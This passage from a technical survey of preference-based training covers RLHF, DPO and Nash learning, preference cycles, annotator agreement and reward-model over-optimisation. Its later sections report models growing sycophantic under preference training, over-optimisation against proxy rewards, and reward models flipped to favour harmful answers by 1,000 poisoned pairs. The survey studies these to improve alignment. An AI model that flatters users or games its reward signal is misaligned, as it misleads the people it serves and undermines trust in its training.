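| Nash learning from human feedback | F | F |
| RLHF and DPO | more than F, at most F² | can grow exponentially with λ, or have no bound |

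For λ = 5, F² is about 6.4, so without a KL limit, RLHF is guaranteed at least 16% of the best average utility and Nash learning at least 39%.

The exponential case arises when annotators mostly compare answers that the policy can't use. Take λ = 10 and three answers, a, b and c. Nearly all users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but 3 in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Almost every comparison involves c, which nearly always wins. Because of those few users, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model ranks b above a. If the reference model almost never produces c, the KL limit rules c out, leaving only a and b. RLHF then favors b, with an average utility of 0.0003, although a would have given 0.1.

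This example requires an extreme mismatch between the compared answers and the answers the reference model would give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model. A milder mismatch is common, since developers often train on pairs of answers written by other models. Like the arguments about coverage and reward variance, this result therefore favors collecting comparisons of the policy's own answers.

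The same analysis applies to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so its highest-ranked language model may not give users the most utility on average.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which replaces the reward model with a network that predicts how often people would prefer one answer to another. NLHF then treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing on its own. Without a KL limit, the equilibrium is the von Neumann winner that Wang and colleagues studied, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

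In the colour example, the policy always produces blue, even after green is added, because blue beats each of the other colours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries because they follow majority preferences, are robust to the addition of similar options, and mix answers when there is no clear winner.

The guarantee on utility follows in a few lines. The sigmoid's slope at zero is 1/4, and its average slope between a utility gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is ℓ = (sigmoid(λ) − 1/2) / λ. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to put straight lines above and below the curve of win rates. The upper line gives

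win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ λ × (average utility of x / 4 − ℓ × average utility of y)

The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If y is that highest-utility policy, the left side is at least zero, so the best average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the NLHF policy. For λ = 5, ℓ is 0.099 and 1/(4ℓ) is 2.5, the same as F. The proof for RLHF has to use the straight lines twice, once for the Borda winner and once for the best answer, so its bound is F².

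NLHF has a better worst case than RLHF, but RLHF can still be better for some groups of people. In the colour example, when second choices are worth 0.5, RLHF's red has a higher total utility than NLHF's blue. NLHF is also harder to train and needs a network that judges pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the connections between these methods and voting theory are still at the preprint stage and not yet settled practice.

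### Preferences that go in a circle

Majority preferences can form a cycle, as in Wang and colleagues' example, even if every individual is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. One third of the population ranks the answers y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, another third ranks them y2, y3, y1, and the rest rank them y3, y1, y2. Two thirds then prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century philosopher who described it.

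No reward model can represent a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no cycle and no majority verdict is a tie, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair. Agreement only requires giving the majority's choice a higher score, so the result doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.

Liu and colleagues then calculate how likely cycles are. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. If at least three annotators each rank n answers at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c1 × e^(−c2 × n), where c1 and c2 are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They extend this result to annotators who are more likely to rank some answers highly, as long as the weights that favour those answers stay within fixed limits.

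This result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds, because it counts a single cycle anywhere as a failure. A thousand answers contain about 166 million sets of three, and a reward model could agree with the majority on nearly every pair even if some of those sets were cyclic. The extended result also concerns the majority within a fixed panel of annotators. In the ranking model that Liu and colleagues use, the chance that a random annotator prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A reward function can therefore represent the preferences of the whole population, and the cycles arise because the panel is small. For example, if a random person prefers y1 to y2 two thirds of the time, a majority of three random people prefers y2 26% of the time. A reward model should arguably average out such accidents.

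In the example with three equal groups, by contrast, the cycle comes from real differences between people, so a larger panel would only confirm it. In such cases NLHF gives each answer a third of the time, while RLHF without a KL penalty tends to settle on one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Liu and colleagues prove that NLHF mixes answers whenever no single answer beats all the others. If one does, NLHF without a KL penalty always gives that answer and never the one the minority prefers, as in the blue example. They also show that such a winner becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers makes a winner about a tenth as likely. This result comes from the same ranking model, so it also partly reflects chance variation in a small panel.

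*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) adds that a preference cycle affects a reward model only if the model's features distinguish the answers in the cycle. The paper splits the model's error into two parts: the information lost by treating different answers as the same, and the error from forcing cyclic preferences into one order. Richer features reduce the first part but expose more cycles. On synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

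Their own example shows a limit of the tradeoff. Suppose y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. The best available prediction is 50% for every pair if the features can't distinguish y1 from y3, and it is still 50% if they can distinguish all three, because the cycle is symmetrical. The error moves from one part to the other, but the total stays the same. More generally, extra features can't worsen the best fit of a reward model that is free to ignore them. The higher total errors with many features therefore probably come from restrictions on the rewards or from how they were fitted, since cycles alone would not produce them.

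### When RLHF does respect majorities

Xiao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, if a single annotator labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and picks the answer that beats all others when there is one.

When annotators label every pair of n answers exactly once, the Borda count puts an answer that beats all the others first. That answer has n − 1 wins, and every other answer has fewer because it has lost at least once. If the labels contain no cycle, the next answer has n − 2 wins, the one after that n − 3, and so on, so the whole ranking is correct. In the colour example, red overtook blue only because it beat green by five votes to nil. With one label per pair, every victory is by one vote to nil, so no answer can gain a lead by winning by a larger margin.

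Both results are correct because they refer to different majorities. With one label per pair, the majority on each pair is one person's judgement. Suppose that for each pair of colours, we ask a random member of the group of five which they prefer. Blue beats both others 36% of the time, red does so 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. RLHF will reproduce the recorded winner, which is red slightly more often than blue, even though three of the five people put blue first.

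The single-label assumption is plausible for real data, since sampling rarely produces the same pair of answers to a prompt twice. But a reward model generalises across similar prompts and answers, so labels from different people on similar pairs can act like repeated votes on the same pair, which brings back the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues' result shows that RLHF need not override the labels in its dataset, but not that those labels represent the wider population.

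A developer with several votes on each pair can reweight the Bradley-Terry loss. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that a suitable reweighting restores both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Blue would then win, but the developer still would not know whether blue gives people more utility.

### Different answers for different groups

All these methods are designed to find one policy for all users. If half of users value only one answer and the other half value only another, a single policy can't have an average utility above 0.5, while a policy given each user's group could reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this idea. Chatbots with user accounts often have some relevant information, such as a person's settings and custom instructions.

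Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. Training a separate policy for each group doesn't work when people belong to several, and training one for each combination is impractical because 20 groups can overlap in about a million combinations. GLHF keeps one distribution over answers for each group. The answers a user sees come from a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions, and each comparison the user makes updates all of those distributions.

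With enough data, every group on the list gets the same guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The group's average utility is at least 1/F of what the best single policy for that group could achieve. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. Small groups therefore need a larger dataset overall, but adding more groups to the list requires little extra data. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, no method can improve on F in the worst case.

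Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They simulated one comparison from each person in the training data and used other people's ratings to measure utility. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 16 personas and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group in each run, where lower is better.

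| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-off group of coffee drinkers, training one policy for everyone with NLHF was worse than no training. It raised the population's average utility but lowered utility for several groups. The untrained policy did much worse on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

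In these main tests, the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher. This means λ is infinite, so F is also infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The results were similar at λ = 4, where the theorem applies, with 1.09 for GLHF against 1.27 for NLHF on coffee, and 1.06 against 1.32 on the sky question.

The experiments differ greatly from training a chatbot. They use a handful of fixed options for one question, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of the data. A developer would also have to decide in advance which groups deserve a guarantee, and would need to know which users belong to them both when collecting comparisons and when answering questions.

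## Measurements of whether real preference data fit the theory

Most of the theorems so far assume that annotators share one reward function and deviate from it only by random noise. They also assume that the odds of choosing one answer over another are a known function of the difference in their rewards, that a fitted reward model stays accurate on the answers a policy will write, and that training reaches its optimum. Researchers have checked some of these assumptions on real preference data, but the way developers collect the data makes others hard to test.

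### How often annotators agree

The newest measurements of agreement are among the lowest. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers matched the majority of their peers 66.2% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices 68.0% of the time, an estimate from 75 comparisons with a standard error of about five points. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, agreed about 77% of the time.

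*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gives an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF, the public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Anthropic got that figure by comparing its researchers' judgments with those of its crowdworkers, so two crowdworkers may agree more often.

If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, much of the disagreement is noise. The theorems allow for noise, and its main drawback is that a developer needs more labels. But these rates come from different tasks, so we can't use them to work out exactly how much of the disagreement is noise rather than taste.

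Noise also limits how well any model can predict a choice. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* trained simple classifiers on language models' internal representations. They picked the preferred answer in HH-RLHF about 58% to 62% of the time, which the paper suggests is close to the limit set by the annotators. An agreement rate of 63% isn't enough to establish that limit, because the limit also depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. Suppose two people from the same pool agree 63% of the time. If every pair of answers has a favourite that 76% of people choose, a perfect predictor would be right 76% of the time. If people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be right only 63% of the time.

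Some wrong labels can be detected only by comparing them with similar records. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) showed a language model similar HH-RLHF records and looked for choices that then became much less likely. A further check confirmed 3,873 records as contradictions. Filters that scored each record by itself missed over 99% of them. A model trained on the data with DPO stayed below chance accuracy on the contradictory records throughout training, while its accuracy on clean records kept improving, so it learned the prevailing convention rather than the exceptions. Scattered errors like these seem to do little harm, but errors that all lean in the same direction can do more.

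### What the choices reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for consistent patterns in seven preference datasets without choosing beforehand which traits to test. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to reconstruct each difference from about four of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, and they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

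These features predicted choices with an average score (AUC) of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for guessing. So a short list of traits achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so we can learn little from the list about how much annotators reward correctness.

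The table lists some of the larger effects. In PRISM, people discussed contested topics with 21 models, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
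| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer answers that deflect unethical requests. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets is therefore training on conflicting preferences, and adding more data would not remove the conflict.

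People within one dataset also differ consistently. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate in Community Alignment by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators prefer paragraphs. This difference violates the assumption of a shared reward, and a model trained on the pooled choices will tend to give those people lists, which makes it less useful to them. Adjusting this preference for each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by at most 1.1 points of AUC, so differences in this preference explain only a small part of the overall disagreement.

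Annotators can also favor or reject a trait for reasons that don't apply to other prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators apparently rejected answers about sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give such answers lower scores even when a user asks about sustainability.

Length is a familiar example. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier work in which preference models and automatic judges favoured longer answers, and people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. But *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that in HH-RLHF's safety data, the preferred refusals tended to be shorter and less formal than the rejected unsafe answers. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to treat long answers as unsafe.

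Voters' preferences look better when a model is asked to explain them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer why voters made 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of the distinct preferences it named. Fifty people who saw some of the same pairs of responses usually found its reasons plausible, but neither they nor GPT-4o had made the original choices. Refusals, the strongest influence that Movva and colleagues found on the site, are not among the seven most common reasons.

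*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) aims to prevent a preference model from attributing a choice to the wrong difference between the options. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and the preference model can use only those. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions predicted new choices better than the same number of random dimensions did. Letting people correct the model's guesses about their tastes improved accuracy further. The experiments didn't include choices between chatbot answers. The named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between those answers, compared with 14% to 17% of the variation between options in the other domains.

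### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

Many researchers blame sycophancy on annotators who reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) tested this by having a language model grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether that validation was warranted. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

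Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. Their conclusion fits the finding that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs that no annotator had compared.

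But a weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, which is a Bradley-Terry reward gap of about 0.35. If agreeableness were the only difference between two answers and β were 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the agreeable one by exp(3.5), or about 35. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 97% of the time. Even Community Alignment's gap of 1.5 points would raise the share from half to about 73%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and answers differ in many ways at once, but the calculation shows why developers can't dismiss a small bias.

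### Preferences in a circle

A reward model can represent only transitive preferences, meaning those without cycles. Liu and colleagues assume that no individual has cyclic preferences, so cycles in their analysis come only from disagreement within a group.

Most preference data can't be used to test either idea. A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so a dataset with two answers per prompt can't contain one. Rankings, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, are transitive by construction, and so are pairs made from scores, as in UltraFeedback. Community Alignment's annotators pick the best of four answers, which doesn't show how they would order the other three.

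Even a dataset with all three comparisons would need repeated votes, because noise alone can produce cycles. If three answers have equal rewards and each pair gets one vote, 25% of the sets will form a cycle. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model still produce a cycle about 13% of the time. An experimenter has to find more cycles than noise alone would produce before concluding that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

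Researchers have tested language models more directly, which matters for AI feedback. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for cycles in the preferences of Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, varying the order of the answers to reduce position bias. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in models' choices as the result of mixing several orderings, each consistent by itself. If the same holds for people, the problem is again competing criteria or tastes.

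For now, preference cycles are mainly a problem for the proofs. A reward model tends to give similar scores to the answers in a balanced cycle, and any of them is then a defensible choice. Without a measured rate of cycles in people's judgements of chatbot answers, nobody can say how often the more serious cases in the impossibility theorems arise.

### Whether the curve has the right shape

Testing whether preferences follow the Bradley-Terry curve requires many votes on each pair, so that the win rates can be checked against a single set of rewards. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets either use one rater per pair or release only the combined verdict. The Bradley-Terry assumption is therefore one of the least tested, although nearly all the theorems share it.

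*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a rough check of Bradley-Terry, which predicts that people will repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%), but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. People were also not very consistent even when they had called one answer much better. If everyone were equally reliable, a repeat rate of 73.9% would mean they picked their favourite about 85% of the time, which is a reward gap of only 1.7 under Bradley-Terry.

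*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, says the model is not a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic, and lists fatigue, instructions and expertise among the other influences on real labels. It recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on new pairs and by the behaviour it produces, and advises against reading its score as an absolute amount of value.

If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a standard Bradley-Terry fit uses the wrong curve. It would estimate true reward gaps of 1 and 4 as 0.89 and 2.65, shrinking the larger gap from four times the smaller one to three times. The answers keep their order, so a developer who only wants the top answer loses little. With a KL penalty, though, the policy's probabilities would be wrong. This error makes the policy more cautious, but other errors in the curve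 could make it overconfident.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

The assumption that reward models stay accurate fails more clearly. Razin, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback that was 17.5 points less accurate on the policy's own answers than on UltraFeedback answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a reward model reverses its ranking of two answers after a rewording that changes neither their substance nor which one people prefer.

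*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs that labeled the harmful answer as preferred, all from one domain. The model's preferences then inverted in seven other domains. Training the underlying language model on the same data had a less complete effect.

Movva and colleagues made a repair of the same size to a 3-billion-parameter reward model they had trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The model scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which a refusal had lost to harmful content, and the score rose to 46.2% with no significant loss on other skills. The votes were sincere, unlike the deliberately harmful pairs in the other experiment, but a developer who used them without checking them would still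 have damaged the model.

### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues found that training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this over-optimisation develops.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the annotators. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score then followed two simple curves:

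- Picking the best of n samples: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a measures the early gains and b measures how fast they erode, and both depend on the method and the proxy. The curve for picking the best sample is a parabola. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returns to zero when d is 5. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, but over a much larger range of KL divergence. The proxy's score keeps improving even as the gold score falls, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

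Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The theory of pessimism might suggest a larger benefit, though the result could depend on the training settings.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and found that its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose at first and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. The loss on test pairs was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so a developer who watched only that loss would have trained for too long.

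More recent experiments show the same pressure under newer training methods. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B against a language model judge whose rubric emphasised a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with rubrics that played down the value. They had picked 20 values likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The effect is modest, but it can occur without human annotators who prefer flattery.

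*PRISM-X* (2026) studied people instead of a gold model, two years after the original PRISM data collection. Preference fine-tuning made models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and people favoured both traits in new comparisons. They also preferred the fine-tuned models to the base model and to personalised prompting. If quick human choices supplied the gold score, Gao and colleagues' curve would show no decline here. But those choices may miss harms, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Better reward models would not fix that, because they would predict the same choices more accurately.

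### Whether trained models rank answers as annotators did

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. It was below 60% for most of the preference-trained models they tested, though one might expect preference training to bring it to 100%.

They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of annotators prefers the chosen answer, the ideal policy's odds of giving it over the rejected one are

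(odds under the reference model) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, 75% of annotators prefer the latter, and β is 0.1. Perfect training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 3^10, or about 59,000, so it ends up about 590 times as likely as the rejected one. If the rejected answer started out a million times as likely, it would still be more likely after perfect training. Such a large initial gap can easily arise when the preferred answer is longer, since every extra token lowers a text's probability.

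The table compares real and ideal accuracy on the AlpacaFarm validation data. Ideal accuracy depends on β, so the table shows its median over a range of β values.

| Model | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted | Accuracy, unadjusted | Ideal, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
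| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Some of the gap comes from how the ideal is defined. When the recorded vote was unanimous, the researchers set α just below 1, which makes the ideal policy almost certain to rank the pair correctly. But a few people can agree by chance, so the true α is often lower.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. By the time validation loss reached its minimum, DPO training of Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Chen and colleagues prove that a pair's ranking becomes correct only when its loss falls to −log sigmoid(β × c), where c is the log of the ratio between the reference model's probabilities for the rejected and preferred answers. With β = 0.1, if the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the loss has to fall from its starting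 value of 0.69 to 0.49. If c is 50, with the same β, the loss has to fall below 0.007, and the model starts to overfit long before that. Results on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B were similar, but all the training used one noisy dataset, and some of the "wrong" rankings may reflect bad labels.

Later work clarifies this result without overturning it. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested policies as judges, and the policies got 64.6% of new UltraFeedback pairs right. That test compares how much each answer's probability has risen, which is what DPO trains for, so a model can learn a preference and still give the rejected answer a higher probability. The contradictory records in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* are another reason a model might not match its training labels, though in that case the mismatch is desirable.

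Low ranking accuracy is therefore a bigger problem for proofs that assume perfect training than for the model itself. People can prefer a model's new answers even if it ranks old pairs badly. Chen and colleagues found that win rate and ranking accuracy rose together only while the model stayed near its starting point. Low ranking accuracy does matter if a developer uses the model's raw probabilities to judge other answers.

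The table sets each assumption beside the evidence.

| Assumption | Theorems that need it | Measurement | Size of the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators share one reward, apart from noise | Bounds on how many comparisons are enough | Agreement of about 63% to 77%, with conflicting tastes between datasets | Moderate overall, large for traits such as refusal and formatting |
| Preferences are transitive | Any result that represents preferences with a reward | Tests on language model judges; most human data can't reveal cycles | Unknown for people |
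| Choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve | Error bounds, the derivation of DPO, recovery of reward gaps | 73.9% of strong and 58.6% of slight preferences repeated | Expected direction, but the shape is largely untested |
| The reward model is accurate on new answers | Guarantees for policies trained against a learned reward | 76.2% accuracy on familiar answers, 58.7% on the policy's own | Large, and worse under strong optimisation |
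| Training reaches the optimum and so ranks pairs nearly as the data do | Equivalence of RLHF and DPO | Ranking accuracy of 40% to 54%, against median ideals of 73% to 99% | 19 to 59 points |

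## How models of 2025 and 2026 use preference data

The theorems mostly assume that people compare answers. In the training recipes developers have documented since 2025, models make most of the comparisons, and some of the feedback no longer consists of comparisons.

These documents describe how developers train their models, but they don't establish whether each stage is necessary. A team may keep a preference stage because it helped an older model, and teams seldom publish a version trained without it. If a team drops the stage, that is only weak evidence that preference data is unnecessary, because the new model may have learned from text that older preference-trained models wrote.

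Developers also differ widely in how much they disclose. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's data and checkpoints, while DeepSeek describes its methods but gives less detail about its data. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models. That includes the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He adds that professional workers still generate datasets for the most popular models.

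*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually full outline of how OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI doesn't give the weight of each signal or say who supplies the judgements behind most of them.

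### The two kinds of reward in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, made RLVR popular. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without SFT or preference data. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, the rewards came only from rules that checked the answer and the format of the reasoning.

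R1 itself went through four stages:

1. SFT on a small set of examples.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, which combined the best answers from the stage 2 model with data on other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks, with rules for reasoning and preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety.

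*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores after each stage of training. The second stage, which trained the model on checkable answers, considerably improved reasoning but had little effect on benchmarks of user preference. The last stage mainly improved instruction following and scores on those benchmarks, by 25% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17% on ArenaHard.

The final gains can't all be attributed to the preference rewards, because the last stage also added general prompts and more training. Demonstrations also helped, as the small SFT set in the first stage substantially raised ArenaHard scores compared with R1-Zero, although it lowered scores on the AIME mathematics competition. The two preference benchmarks also use language models as judges, and DeepSeek had used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to make the comparisons for the helpfulness reward. Some of the improvement may reflect preferences that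 DeepSeek-V3 shares with the benchmark judges.

### Model judges in Olmo 3

The preference stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, used about 260,000 pairs of answers, which models both wrote and ranked. In roughly half of the pairs, the larger model's answer won by rule. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest, choosing among answers from a pool of 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs covered the last turn of longer conversations.

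The developers used this stage partly to control the length of answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the pairs ranked by model size had a similar bias. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered scores on mathematics after DPO, but *Olmo 3* reports that the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. The model that gave shorter answers also did better after reinforcement learning, possibly because it could fit more useful reasoning within the limit on answer length.

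No person had ranked the training pairs, but the developers still relied on people's preferences to decide what kind of model to release. They used the same informal tests to choose between checkpoints at every stage. These choices are hard to count as preference data because they leave no dataset, but they can determine traits such as response length for every user.

In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, programs check answers to mathematics and coding problems, and whether answers follow precise instructions. For general chat, the reward is a score between 0 and 1 from a language model, Qwen3 32B, which is sometimes given a reference answer for comparison. The developers call the whole stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although it includes these model-scored prompts. Chat made up about 20% of the prompts for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, and 29% for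 Olmo 3 Instruct.

These scores are ratings, but the algorithm, a variant of GRPO, uses them in a relative way. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates

advantage of an answer = its score − the average score of its group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If the judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, the advantages don't change, just as adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model. But unlike a ranking, the scores preserve the size of the gaps between answers.

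Standard GRPO then discards some of this information by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 0.9 and 0.3, and two answers to another score 0.62 and 0.58. The advantages are ±0.3 and ±0.02, but the division makes them all ±1, so both prompts have equal influence. Olmo 3 leaves out the division, so the first prompt has 15 times as much influence as the second. This partly addresses Zhao and colleagues' complaint that rankings don't show where the choice of answer matters most, provided the judge's scores are comparable across prompts.

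Olmo 3's developers also leave out the KL penalty during this stage. *Olmo 3* describes this as common practice, citing the GLM-4.5 model among others, and reports that it did not cause over-optimisation. This may be because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. When the developers rewarded only precise instruction following, it improved but chat quality fell, whereas training on the full mixture of tasks improved instruction following and kept chat quality high.

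### Whether RLVR has replaced RLHF

RLVR has taken over much of the computation and attention. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a trend towards more computation at every stage, with a growing share for RLVR. The full reinforcement learning run for the 32B reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and the model's scores were still rising when the run ended. Lambert also says that human preferences "haven't gone away", but that work on them now moves more slowly and attracts less interest.

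For a while, the claim that preference tuning had been replaced was nearly true of models built only to reason. According to *Olmo 3*, most recent open projects of this kind had skipped it because developers saw it as a way to match human values rather than improve ability. To test that choice, the Olmo team ran the same reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on a 7B model, with and without DPO beforehand. The table shows the average of ten benchmarks and two of the individual scores.

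| Training after SFT | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
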